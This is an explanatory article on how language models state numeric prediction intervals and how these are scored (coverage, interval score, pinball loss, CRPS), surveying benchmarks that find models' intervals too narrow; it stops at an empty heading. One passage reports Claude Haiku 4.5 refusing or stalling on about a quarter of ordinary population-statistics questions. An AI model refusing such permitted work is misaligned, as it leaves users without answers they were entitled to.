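# Eliciting and displaying calibrated numeric intervals from language models

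## What a numeric interval claims and how it is scored

A prediction interval is a lower and an upper bound that, in the forecaster's judgment, contain an unknown value with a stated probability. A builder who says there is a 90% chance that a job will cost between 70 and 150 thousand dollars has given one. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) list national weather centres, COVID-19 forecasters and the organisers of forecasting competitions among those who work with such intervals. Language models now give them too, for costs, dates, populations and most other numeric quantities.

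Models sometimes give a range when nobody has asked for one. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tests numerical forecasting by language models, reproduces the reply of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a question about the population of Montreal in 2027. The model estimated about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. The low end corresponded to a decline like those projected by Quebec's statistical institute, and the high end to a continuation of the recent trend. The reply ended by offering a new estimate if the user had meant the city proper rather than the metropolitan area.

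This is a sensible answer, but nobody can check it, because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. A count of 5 million would be a serious failure for a range that should contain the true value 99 times in 100, but unremarkable for one that should contain it 60 times in 100. Each end of the range also describes a scenario, and the reply doesn't include the likelihood of growth faster than the recent trend. The uncertainty about which area is meant matters more than either of these problems, since the city proper has fewer than half of the metropolitan area's people and its population is far below the whole range. In their own test, Qin and Andriushchenko state a probability, 90% in most runs, and give the model a rule for what counts as the answer.

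Suppose GPT-5.1 had attached 90% to its range. That figure, the interval's nominal level, would have meant a 90% probability that the 2027 population falls between the bounds. By the usual convention, it would also have meant a 5% chance of a population below 4.52 million and a 5% chance of one above 4.96 million. The bounds are then the 5% and 95% quantiles, the values below which 5% and 95% of the probability lies, and the interval is called central or equal-tailed. The convention matters because many pairs of numbers enclose 90% of the same distribution. For example, renovation costs can overrun by a lot but undershoot by only a little, so the shortest 90% range for a renovation sits lower than the equal-tailed one. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) treats the two as separate targets with separate scoring problems. All the scores below are for equal-tailed intervals.

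### One value, an average and a spread

A range can describe one future value, the average of a population, or the spread of the individuals in it, and people confuse the three. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) separates them with an invented game in which players slide boulders over ice. Slides of the standard boulder average 100 metres, with a standard deviation (the common measure of spread) of 15.3 metres, so 95% of single slides end between about 70 and 130 metres. The average is much easier to estimate precisely. Its standard error, which measures how far an estimate from a sample tends to be from the true value, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of slides. With 1,000 slides, the standard error is about half a metre, and the 95% interval for the average is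 about one metre either side of the estimate. More slides would narrow this interval but not the range of 70 to 130 metres for single slides.

A player with one slide left needs the wide range. Hofman and colleagues found that people who saw only the narrow range overestimated how much a better boulder would help them. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports the same kind of error among doctors, data scientists and professors.

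Real measurements show the same pattern as the boulders. In *Coverage Intervals*, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) analyze sixteen measurements of the iron content of a reference ore, which average 67.10% with a standard deviation of 0.47. The 95% interval for the average runs from 66.85 to 67.35 and contains only seven of the sixteen measurements. The standard 95% interval for one further measurement runs from about 66.07 to 68.13 and contains fifteen of them.

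In the boulder game, an interval for the next slide and a range for the spread of slides look the same, because the player knows nothing that distinguishes the next slide from the others. The two differ when someone knows more about the particular case. A homeowner with a signed quote for a kitchen should give a far narrower range for its cost than the range for all kitchens in town. To estimate the spread itself, statisticians have a separate tool called the tolerance interval. Stoudt and colleagues explain that it needs two percentages, one for the share of the population to enclose and one for the confidence of enclosing it.

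Tests of language models differ in the quantity to be estimated. QuantSightBench has questions on single outcomes, such as the world's silver supply deficit in 2025. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asks for averages, such as the mean weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain blood mercury level. These adults' weights differ by tens of kilograms, but a good interval for their mean may be only a few kilograms wide. An interval that covers the spread of individuals will nearly always contain the mean but be too wide to be very useful. If the question concerns a single case, an interval for the average will be too narrow and will constantly miss.

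In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) ask models about fixed facts, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and call the models' ranges confidence intervals. Classical statistics uses that term more narrowly, for intervals from a procedure that captures the true value in a given share of repeated samples. Stoudt and colleagues stress that this confidence level guarantees nothing about any single interval. A model that writes down two bounds follows no such procedure. It gives a probability that this particular unknown lies between them, so "prediction interval" fits better, even when the unknown is a present fact.

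### Missing knowledge and chance

The width of an honest interval comes from two kinds of uncertainty, epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so learning more reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself. The standard example is the toss of a fair coin, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies to language models. No extra context or training data will get a model past 50% for heads.

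The uncertainty about the pennies is purely epistemic, since the number of coins that fit on Pennsylvania does not vary. Montreal's population in 2027 involves both missing knowledge and chance, because a model can look up the latest count but not next year's migration. A calibrated 90% interval has to allow for both, and its bounds don't show how much of the width comes from each. If the width comes mostly from missing knowledge, a search or a clarifying question, such as GPT-5.1's offer about the city proper, will narrow it. If it comes from chance, the recipient can only leave slack in the budget. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) hold that people draw this distinction naturally, and that it affects how extreme their probability judgments are.

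The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Someone with a full physical description of a coin in mid-air could predict the toss better than chance, so the same toss counts as aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of a straight line that fits some data badly. One school counts the error as irreducible, and so aleatoric, because more data will not remove it, while another points out that a curve would. Language models' answers also vary with the wording of the prompt, which is a sort of chance unrelated to the quantity being estimated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, though still a possible foundation. Scoring does not depend on the distinction, because a miss gets the same penalty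 whatever caused it.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

No single outcome can refute a 90% interval. If the builder's job ends up costing 160, that is what should happen on one job in ten. Checking takes many intervals with known answers. The share of them that contain the true value is their coverage:

coverage = (number of questions where l ≤ y ≤ u) / (number of questions)

where l and u are the bounds and y is the true value. A forecaster is calibrated when coverage agrees with the nominal level over many intervals. If 90% intervals cover only 75% of the answers, they are too narrow for their level. The precise word for this fault is overprecision, although many papers say overconfidence. Sharpness is simply how narrow the intervals are, true or not.

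Coverage alone is easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko observe that a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" achieves perfect coverage. Its 100% coverage would miss a 90% target, but a model can also hit that target exactly with useless intervals, by answering "between zero and a trillion" on nine questions out of ten and giving a tiny range that is sure to miss on the tenth. Scoring sharpness alone rewards intervals that are too narrow, since the sharpest interval is a single number. A usable score has to penalize both poor coverage and wide intervals.

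### The interval score

The standard one goes back to a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler, and the names interval score and Winkler score refer to the same formula. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and a true value y:

- if y lies inside the interval, score = u − l
- if y lies below it, score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y)
- if y lies above it, score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u)

A lower score is better. At the 90% level, α is 0.10, so each unit by which the interval misses adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. For example, somebody might have given any of three 90% ranges for a cost that turns out to be 130.

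| Range | Width | Distance missed | Charge for the miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–110 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| 70–150 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 10–1,000 | 990 | 0 | 0 | 990 |

The range 70–150 scores best by a wide margin. The range 10–1,000 contains the true value but scores worse than the narrow range that missed it, which seems right because a range that wide would help nobody plan. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that forecast financial returns, applies the same formula to 80% intervals. It calls excessive width "cowardice" and narrow ranges that miss "recklessness."

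Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper bound by one dollar always adds one dollar of width, but it removes 20 dollars of penalty if the cost ends up above the bound. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a cost above the bound exceeds 5%, so the best upper bound is the forecaster's own 95% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound is the 5% quantile.

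If a forecaster thinks every cost from 50 to 150 is equally likely, their honest 90% interval is 55 to 145. Its expected score is 95, the width of 90 plus an average penalty of 5 for misses, and lower is better. Widening the interval to 50–150 removes the penalty but raises the score to 100. Narrowing it to 70–130 raises the expected score to 140, and narrowing it to 90–110 raises it to 340. Statisticians call a score like this proper because nobody can expect to do better by reporting anything other than what they believe.

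A lucky guess on one question can beat sound judgment, so only average scores over many questions are meaningful. Had the cost come in at 105, the range 90–110 would have scored 20 and beaten 70–150, which would have scored 80. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes the score as flat within the bounds, with a slope of 2/α outside them, so an interval gains nothing from having the truth near its middle.

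Those averages are comparable only between intervals with the same nominal level. The penalty per unit missed is 10 at the 80% level and 200 at the 99% level, so the range 90–110 would have scored 220 as an 80% interval and 4,020 as a 99% one. The sign convention also needs checking because, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), an influential 2007 paper treated higher scores as better, whereas most recent literature treats lower scores as better.

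### The same score on logarithms

The interval score is in the same units as the quantity being predicted, so questions with large answers can dominate a plain average. The true answers in QuantSightBench range from fractions below 1 to numbers above 100,000. A slightly inaccurate interval for a city's population would outweigh all the questions about percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take natural logarithms of the bounds and the true value before applying the formula.

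On a logarithmic scale, the width of an interval is the logarithm of the ratio between its bounds. The range 70–150 scores ln(150/70), or about 0.76, and 10–1,000 scores ln(100), or about 4.61. The range 90–110 has a width of about 0.20 and misses the true value of 130 by ln(130/110), or about 0.167. The penalty is 20 times the miss, which brings its score to about 3.54. The three ranges rank in the same order as they do under the plain score. But if the same costs and ranges were in millions of dollars, the plain scores would be a million times larger, while the logarithmic scores would not change.

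*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that errors after taking logarithms can be interpreted as relative errors, and are close to percentage errors as long as forecast and truth differ by no more than a factor of two or three. The score also remains proper because the logarithm preserves order. The 95% quantile of the logarithm of the cost is the logarithm of the 95% quantile of the cost, so honest bounds still give the best expected score.

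Taking logarithms of the finished scores, instead of the bounds and the answers, destroys the property. The logarithm of a tiny number is a large negative one, so a very narrow interval that happened to contain the answer would get an extremely good score, while the logarithm would shrink the penalties for narrow intervals that missed. In simulations by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models scored best under that scheme.

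The logarithm is undefined for zero and negative numbers. A company's profit or a change in employment may be negative, and even when a quantity can't be negative, a lower bound of zero makes the interval infinitely wide on the log scale. A common fix is to add a small constant a to every bound and every true value before taking logs. As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues suggest that the constant makes little difference for values above 5a and a negligible difference above 50a. For smaller values it affects the scores more, and the choice of a can change which model ranks first. If a is very large, the scoring is effectively back on the original scale.

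Whether the logarithmic version is better depends on who is using the score. A household pays its bills in dollars, so a 50% overrun on a roof hurts more than a 50% overrun on a doorbell. Bosse and colleagues report a similar argument from epidemiology, that extra weight on large outbreaks directs attention to the situations that matter most for public health. In their comparison of seven models that had forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, the ranking by average score changed between the two scales, although the combined forecast of all the teams stayed on top. For comparing models across unrelated questions, ratios are about the only common measure, so the logarithmic version seems the right default there.

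Published scores are not directly comparable if they use different logarithm bases. Epstein and colleagues measure interval width in powers of ten, so a range from a trillion to a hundred trillion has a width of 2. This is the logarithmic score with base 10, and its values are smaller by a factor of about 2.3 than those computed with natural logarithms.

### Pinball loss and CRPS

A forecast can be a single quantile ("there is a 95% chance that it will cost less than this") or a complete distribution. Each has its own score, and both scores belong to the same family as the interval score.

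For one quantile the score is the pinball loss. If q is the forecast of the quantile at level τ, then

- pinball loss = τ × (y − q) when the true value y lies above q
- pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) when it lies at or below q

The pinball loss weights errors by their direction. For a 95% quantile, each unit by which the truth exceeds the forecast adds 0.95 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.05, so the expected loss is lowest at a level the truth seldom exceeds. At the median (τ = 0.5), errors in both directions count equally, and the loss is half the absolute error.

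Allen and colleagues write the interval score as the sum of the two bounds' pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α. For the range 90–110 and a cost of 130, the loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 for the lower bound and 0.95 × 20 = 19 for the upper bound. Multiplying their sum, 21, by 20 gives the 420 in the table. The separate losses can also be more informative than the total because they show which bound contributed more to the score, which in cost estimates will often be the upper one.

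For a whole distribution the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for every x below the true value y and 1 from there on. F climbs gradually from 0 to 1, whereas a forecaster with perfect foresight would have drawn a single step at y. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between these two curves over all x. It is in the same units as the quantity, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. If the cost is 130, a forecast of exactly 100 scores 30, while a forecast centered on 100 that spreads its probability evenly from 50 to 150 scores about 17.3, which is better because lower scores are better.

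The CRPS, like the interval score, can be calculated from pinball losses. Twice the pinball loss, averaged over many evenly spaced quantiles, approximates the CRPS, and the European COVID-19 forecasting project in the study by Bosse and colleagues collected 23 quantiles per forecast for this purpose. An alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened and becomes infinitely bad if that probability was zero, whereas the CRPS stays finite. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes this as robustness but acknowledges that it may seem lenient in some settings.

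In OPENESTIMATE, Renda and colleagues have language models choose a standard type of distribution and supply its parameters. They score these distributions with the CRPS, which they report as their measure of calibration. The CRPS is not purely a measure of calibration, however, because a model can also lower it by becoming sharper. Coverage more directly tests whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

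### Noise in measured coverage

Coverage measured on a finite test is an estimate. If a model's true coverage is p and the test has N independent questions, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 100 questions and a true coverage of 90%, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would score between 84% and 96% in about 19 out of 20 such tests. A result of 86% on 100 questions therefore does not show that a model is miscalibrated, and two models that score 86% and 91% might well be equally good.

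The standard error shrinks slowly, and at the 90% level it takes 900 questions to bring it down to one percentage point. It would be about 2.2 points for the 178 quantities in OPENESTIMATE, 1.3 points for the 500 test questions of Epstein and colleagues, and just under one point for the 1,000 questions in QuantSightBench. The best of the eleven models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached 79.1% at a nominal 90%, about eleven standard errors short, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall.

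All of this assumes that the questions are independent, which is often false. A hundred questions about prices in the same month all depend on one inflation figure, so a surprise in that figure causes many misses at once. The noise is then larger than the formula gives, and in the worst case it is as large as it would be with only a handful of questions.

### Average coverage and coverage within a kind of question

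Even a large test can hide miscalibration if it reports only overall coverage. Suppose half the questions concern small quantities and half concern large ones, and a model's 90% intervals cover 98% of the small and 82% of the large. Overall coverage is 90%, so the model looks calibrated, but for someone who asks only about large quantities, its intervals will miss 18% of the time instead of 10%. Allen and colleagues describe this cancelling of biases as the standard weakness of coverage checks. They add that many methods of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to resize intervals, reach the right average coverage while giving easy and hard cases intervals of the same length.

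The obvious remedy is to check coverage within groups of questions, but the groups need to be chosen carefully. Qin and Andriushchenko group their results by the size of the true value and find lower coverage for very large values. Even a flawless forecaster would show some of this pattern, because true values above the 95% quantile are misses, and surprisingly high values tend to fall in the top group. Grouping by something known before the true value is, such as the topic, the width of the interval or the size of its midpoint, avoids this.

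The strictest version of the idea sorts by the interval itself. Among all the occasions on which a model says "70 to 150", the truth should fall below 70 in 5% of cases and above 150 in another 5%. Allen and colleagues call an interval forecast with this property auto-calibrated, and they split the average interval score so as to measure departures from it:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

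Uncertainty is the score from giving one constant interval for every question, set at the 5% and 95% quantiles of all the outcomes. Miscalibration is the amount by which the forecaster's score would fall if each interval matched the true quantiles of the outcomes that follow intervals like it. Discrimination is how much better those corrected intervals score than the constant interval, so it measures how well the forecaster tells one case from another. If a model has poor calibration but good discrimination, its intervals contain useful information, and a later correction can fix the calibration. If discrimination is low, even the corrected intervals will score little better than the constant interval.

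Since a model rarely gives the same two bounds twice, nobody can compute these terms directly. Allen and colleagues estimate them by assuming that higher bounds go with higher outcomes. Plain grouping needs no such assumption, but noise is again a problem. QuantSightBench has 55 education questions, and coverage measured on them alone has a standard error of four points, compared with less than one point for the full thousand questions.

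## How often models' stated intervals contain the true value

In nearly every published test, models' stated intervals contain the true value less often than their nominal level. The shortfall varies widely. In one test of 90% intervals, the best model's intervals contained the true value 79% of the time, while in a test of 95% intervals, the worst model's did so 9% of the time. The questions, the wording of the request and the accuracy of the models' estimates all contribute to this spread, so no single figure describes how overprecise language models are.

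### Forecasts of news events

Qin and Andriushchenko used news articles to generate QuantSightBench's 1,000 questions, whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, eleven models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval. Every model had a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025, so none should have known the answers from training.

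Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the target, with intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. The open-weight models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 came last at 62.7% and 61.5%. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models mostly beat older ones. Models did worst on large numbers. When the true value lay between 1 and 10, most models covered it more than 80% of the time, but above 100,000 most fell below 65% and several below 50%. Grouping results by true value exaggerates such a decline, but most of it is probably real, because each group spans roughly a factor of ten and few outcomes are surprising enough to change group.

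Some of the questions may not have been forecasts. One of the paper's three example questions is how many deaths had been confirmed in the Air India Flight 171 crash by October 2025. The answer is 260, but the plane crashed in June 2025, and the Indian investigators' preliminary report in July already listed 241 dead on board and 19 on the ground. Another is what annual sum developed nations had agreed to provide in climate finance by 2035. Governments settled on 300 billion dollars at the UN conference in Baku in November 2024. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recall, but an article from October can repeat a figure from June, and a question generated from that article will look like a question about October.

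Questions like these make the models look better at forecasting than they are, because a model that finds the answer can put a narrow range around it. If a fifth of the questions were of this kind and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 98% of them, its coverage of the genuine forecasts would be about 74%. The real share is unknown and can't be estimated from three examples picked for illustration.

### Facts and population statistics

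A fixed fact involves no chance, so a model whose interval misses it has misjudged its own knowledge. Epstein and colleagues drew 500 questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition in which contestants estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten. They asked small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to give whole-number exponents as bounds at stated confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained about 65% of the answers.

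Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level did not clearly increase how often its intervals contained the true answer. The intervals contained 63% of the true answers at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level, each with a standard error of about two percentage points.

The model's misses were also large. At the 99% level, its average interval score was about 238, which includes a penalty of 200 for each power of ten by which an interval misses. If the average interval was a few powers of ten wide, nearly all of the score came from penalties, and the missed answers were on average a little over three powers of ten outside the bounds. A few enormous misses may account for much of this, because the answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

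Some misses may come from errors in the answer key. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so covering the state with a square grid of pennies would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ of them. The key gives 10¹³. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right, but the scoring would count it as a miss. This is one of only four examples in the paper, too few to estimate how often the key is wrong, but such errors limit the coverage that any sensible model can reach.

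In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) report the lowest coverage of all. They asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The questions came in equal parts from a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, an international collection of health statistics and the job site Glassdoor. The models' 95% intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the true values. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

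Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the questions, mostly because it refused or asked for clarification, compared with fewer than 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that skips hard questions will look more accurate than it is, so comparisons between models call for some caution. Even the models that answered every question gave intervals that contained the true value far less than 95% of the time, so this caution does not apply to the general shortfall.

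Renda and colleagues also used NHANES and Glassdoor, along with the investment database PitchBook, and their results are less discouraging. They compared models' estimates of 178 statistics with estimates based on five random cases, such as five patients or five job advertisements. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of the five-case estimates. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the five-case estimates on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of the wage ones. Against estimates based on thirty cases, it was closer on only 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the wage ones, but still on 51% of the financial ones. The financial figure probably held steady because a few giant funding rounds dominate the averages in PitchBook, so even thirty companies give a poor estimate.

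The models' distributions were too narrow for PitchBook's financial statistics and NHANES's health statistics, but too wide for Glassdoor. In a calibrated bell-shaped forecast, about 95% of true values would fall within two standard deviations of the centre. For the best models, a little over 80% of the NHANES values fell within that range, and it took three standard deviations to cover the same share of the PitchBook values. The Glassdoor forecasts were a rare exception to the pattern of overprecision, but they were less accurate than estimates based on five job advertisements, and their CRPS was at least 2.4 times as high (lower is better).

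### Models released since April 2026

The gap persists in newer models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 models forecast events in simulated worlds, including FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. The researchers paused eight FreeCiv games at turn 60, gave the models a written report on each and asked for percentiles of various quantities up to 150 turns later. They then continued each game 1,000 times from the same position. This gave a distribution of outcomes, so a miss can't be attributed to a single unusual result.

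The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained between 22% and 77% of the outcomes, depending on the model. More capable models tended to score better on these questions. All the models ran at low reasoning settings where those could be controlled. They saw only a report, whereas the replays started from the full game state. Some of the shortfall from 90% may reflect this missing information, but a calibrated forecaster would have widened its ranges to allow for it.

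The models' intervals were also too low, because most quantities in FreeCiv grow strongly after turn 60 and the models expected too little growth. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, rather than at most 25%. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases in US states, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. If more than half of outcomes exceed the stated 75th percentile, that percentile is lower than the typical outcome. Widening the range equally in both directions would be a clumsy remedy, because the forecast itself is too low.

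In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) had AI agents write and run code to estimate causal effects in data from invented scenarios, such as farmers receiving an irrigation subsidy. Across all models, the agents' 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time. The figure was 46% for GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score on the benchmark's main exam.

These intervals come from calculations on supplied data, so they probably fail for different reasons than intervals for remembered statistics do. The usual formulas in statistical software allow only for sampling error, the chance variation in which cases end up in the data. In CausalDS, some important variables are missing from the data and others are measured with noise. An agent that handles these problems badly will get a wrong estimate with a small margin of error.

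### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread comes from the different nominal levels, since 65% coverage is a worse result for a 99% interval than for a 90% one. A rough conversion to interval width makes the results easier to compare. If a model's errors are normally distributed around the midpoints of its intervals, a 90% interval should reach 1.645 standard deviations to either side. One that covers only 79.1% of answers reaches about 1.256, so it would have to be 1.3 times as wide to cover 90%.

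| Test | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, best model | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, worst model | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| Lee and colleagues, FreeCiv, best model | 90% | 77% | 1.4 times |
| Lee and colleagues, FreeCiv, worst model | 90% | 22% | 5.9 times |
| Epstein and colleagues, average | 99% | 65% | 2.8 times |
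| Leban and colleagues, all models | 95% | 39% | 3.8 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, best result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, worst result | 95% | 9% | 17 times |

The multiples are only a guide, because real errors include more extreme values than a bell curve does, but they show that the nominal level explains little. Hobor and colleagues tested much stronger models, yet the best result in their test is worse than the average for the small models that estimated powers of ten.

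The conversion also treats every miss as the result of too narrow an interval, when the central estimate may be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical error in Hobor and colleagues' test was about 90% of the true value, compared with about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5. When an estimate is that far off, only a very wide interval would contain the answer. Access to information matters because it can affect the accuracy of the estimate. The models in QuantSightBench could search the news, while those in the population tests had to work from memory.

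However, an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a good range. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models act as a panel of experts and predict success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The two leading models' predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 to 0.98, but the panelists' "plausibility ranges" contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Like GPT-5.1's "plausible range" for Montreal, these ranges have no stated probability, and *Scalable Delphi* cautions against reading them as calibrated intervals.

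### Two readings of "95% confidence interval"

The wording of the request may have lowered coverage in Hobor and colleagues' test. They call the models' ranges credible intervals, the usual term for intervals that express a degree of belief. But one of their sample questions asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as a survey's margin of error. If 40% of 5,000 survey respondents say yes, the 95% interval for sampling error runs from about 38.6% to 41.4%. Someone who only half remembers the result is far less certain than that, so a model that puts the survey's margin of error around its own rough guess will miss the true value nearly every time.

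Renda and colleagues' prompts are harder to read this way, although their best-known precaution is against a different reading. The prompts ask for uncertainty about "the population-level parameter, not the variation across individual observations", to stop the model from giving the spread of individual weights or salaries, which would make the interval too wide. Other parts of the prompts address sampling error more directly. One version asks the model how certain it is about the parameter. Another defines the 5th percentile as a value with only a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, which is plainly a question about belief.

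The results fit the suspicion that wording affects coverage. Two standard deviations to either side of an estimate make roughly a 95% interval, and for the best of Renda and colleagues' models, these intervals contained over 80% of the NHANES statistics. In the other test, no model's intervals contained more than 44% of the true values across its four sources, one of which was NHANES. But the two tests also used different models and questions, and neither team changed only the wording.

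Wording can't be the whole explanation. Coverage was also poor when Epstein and colleagues asked for a "confidence interval" for quantities that don't come from surveys, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. And in Hobor and colleagues' test, the models' estimates themselves were often badly wrong. For percentages from NHANES, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. The models seem to guess low when they are unsure how common a condition is, and no reading of "confidence interval" would cause that. To settle how much the wording matters, someone would have to ask the same models the same 400 questions, but request two numbers that have a 95% chance of enclosing the true percentage instead of a "confidence interval".

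### Whether width follows error

A model's intervals can be too narrow on average and still be informative if they are wider where its estimates are worse. Qin and Andriushchenko checked this by comparing each interval's width with the distance from its midpoint to the true value, both divided by the true value. For all eleven models, wider intervals tended to have larger errors, although the strength of the relationship varied a lot.

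Dividing by the true value creates some of this relationship by itself. Suppose a model answers "50 to 150" to two questions whose true values are 60 and 140. Both intervals are 100 wide, and both midpoints are off by 40. After the division, the width is 1.67 and the error 0.67 for the first question, and the width is 0.71 and the error 0.29 for the second. The larger width now goes with the larger error, although the original widths and errors were identical. Dividing by the midpoint of the interval would avoid this particular problem.

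Models also seem not to widen their intervals enough on harder questions. Coverage was about 86% on questions where the models searched once and about 65% where they searched five times, and they presumably searched more when the information was hard to find. Renda and colleagues ranked each model's answers by stated uncertainty and by error. The two rankings agreed well for health statistics but not reliably for finance or wages, so a wide interval is a useful warning only in some subjects.

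Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the same sensitivity by reversing the task. Their LifeEval questions give a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model estimates the age at death, then states the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Because the interval widths are fixed, the model only has to judge how likely a given interval is to be right. The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables.

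For a range of one year, the average stated confidence across eleven models was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a range of twenty years, average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose too little as the range widened, so the models were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

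The averages hide a large difference between reasoning models and the others. The five reasoning models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated an average confidence of 53.5%, when the true probability averaged 54.2%, and the correlation between the two was 0.94. The other six stated an average of 66.5% against a true 52.8%, with a correlation of 0.48. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% on average and hardly adjusted for how hard the question was.

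Training data may have helped some of the models. An AI judge found strong signs in 22% of the answers that the model knew the actual life tables, including over 70% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard-easy effect remained in the answers without any such signs. Lifespans are still about as favourable a subject as a model could get, because the chance involved is well understood and the statistics are widely published. Near-perfect average calibration on lifespans is therefore weak evidence that a model's intervals will be well calibrated for a quantity like next year's silver deficit.

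### People's intervals

People also tend to give intervals that are too narrow. In an early study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that should have contained the answer 98% of the time, and roughly 40% of the answers fell outside. By the rough conversion above, the students' ranges would have needed to be about 2.8 times as wide, the same multiple as for the small models in Epstein and colleagues' test. Later experiments have commonly found that people's 90% ranges contain the answer about half the time.

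All eleven models in QuantSightBench did better than this, with 90% intervals that covered between 61.5% and 79.1% of the answers. This isn't enough to conclude that the models are better calibrated than people, because they could search hundreds of thousands of articles, whereas people in the classic experiments mostly answered general-knowledge questions from memory. Giving people and models the same questions and sources would settle which are better calibrated, but none of these studies did so.

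Psychologists distinguish overprecision, which is being too certain of the truth, from two other forms of overconfidence. Michael and colleagues describe these as overestimation, in which people think they are better than they are, and overplacement, in which they wrongly believe they are better than others. Someone who is too sure that a multiple-choice answer is correct shows both overestimation and overprecision, so multiple-choice questions can't be used to separate the two. Asking for a 90% interval avoids this problem because the confidence level is fixed and the person or model chooses only the bounds.

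Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin reported in 2004 that people also do better when they judge somebody else's interval than when they produce their own. The reasoning models' good average results on LifeEval, which gave them the interval width, may be another example of this. However, no model in these tests answered the same questions in both formats, and calibration is unusually easy on LifeEval's subject.

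The similarity between people and models has several possible explanations. Michael and colleagues point out that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, which is enough to produce overconfidence on any sufficiently hard test. They add that a fallible reasoner doesn't know which relevant facts it lacks. Models may also imitate the overprecise people whose text they learn from, and human raters may reward answers that sound sure. Listeners' preference for informative answers, discussed later, would push both people and models toward overprecision.

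### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

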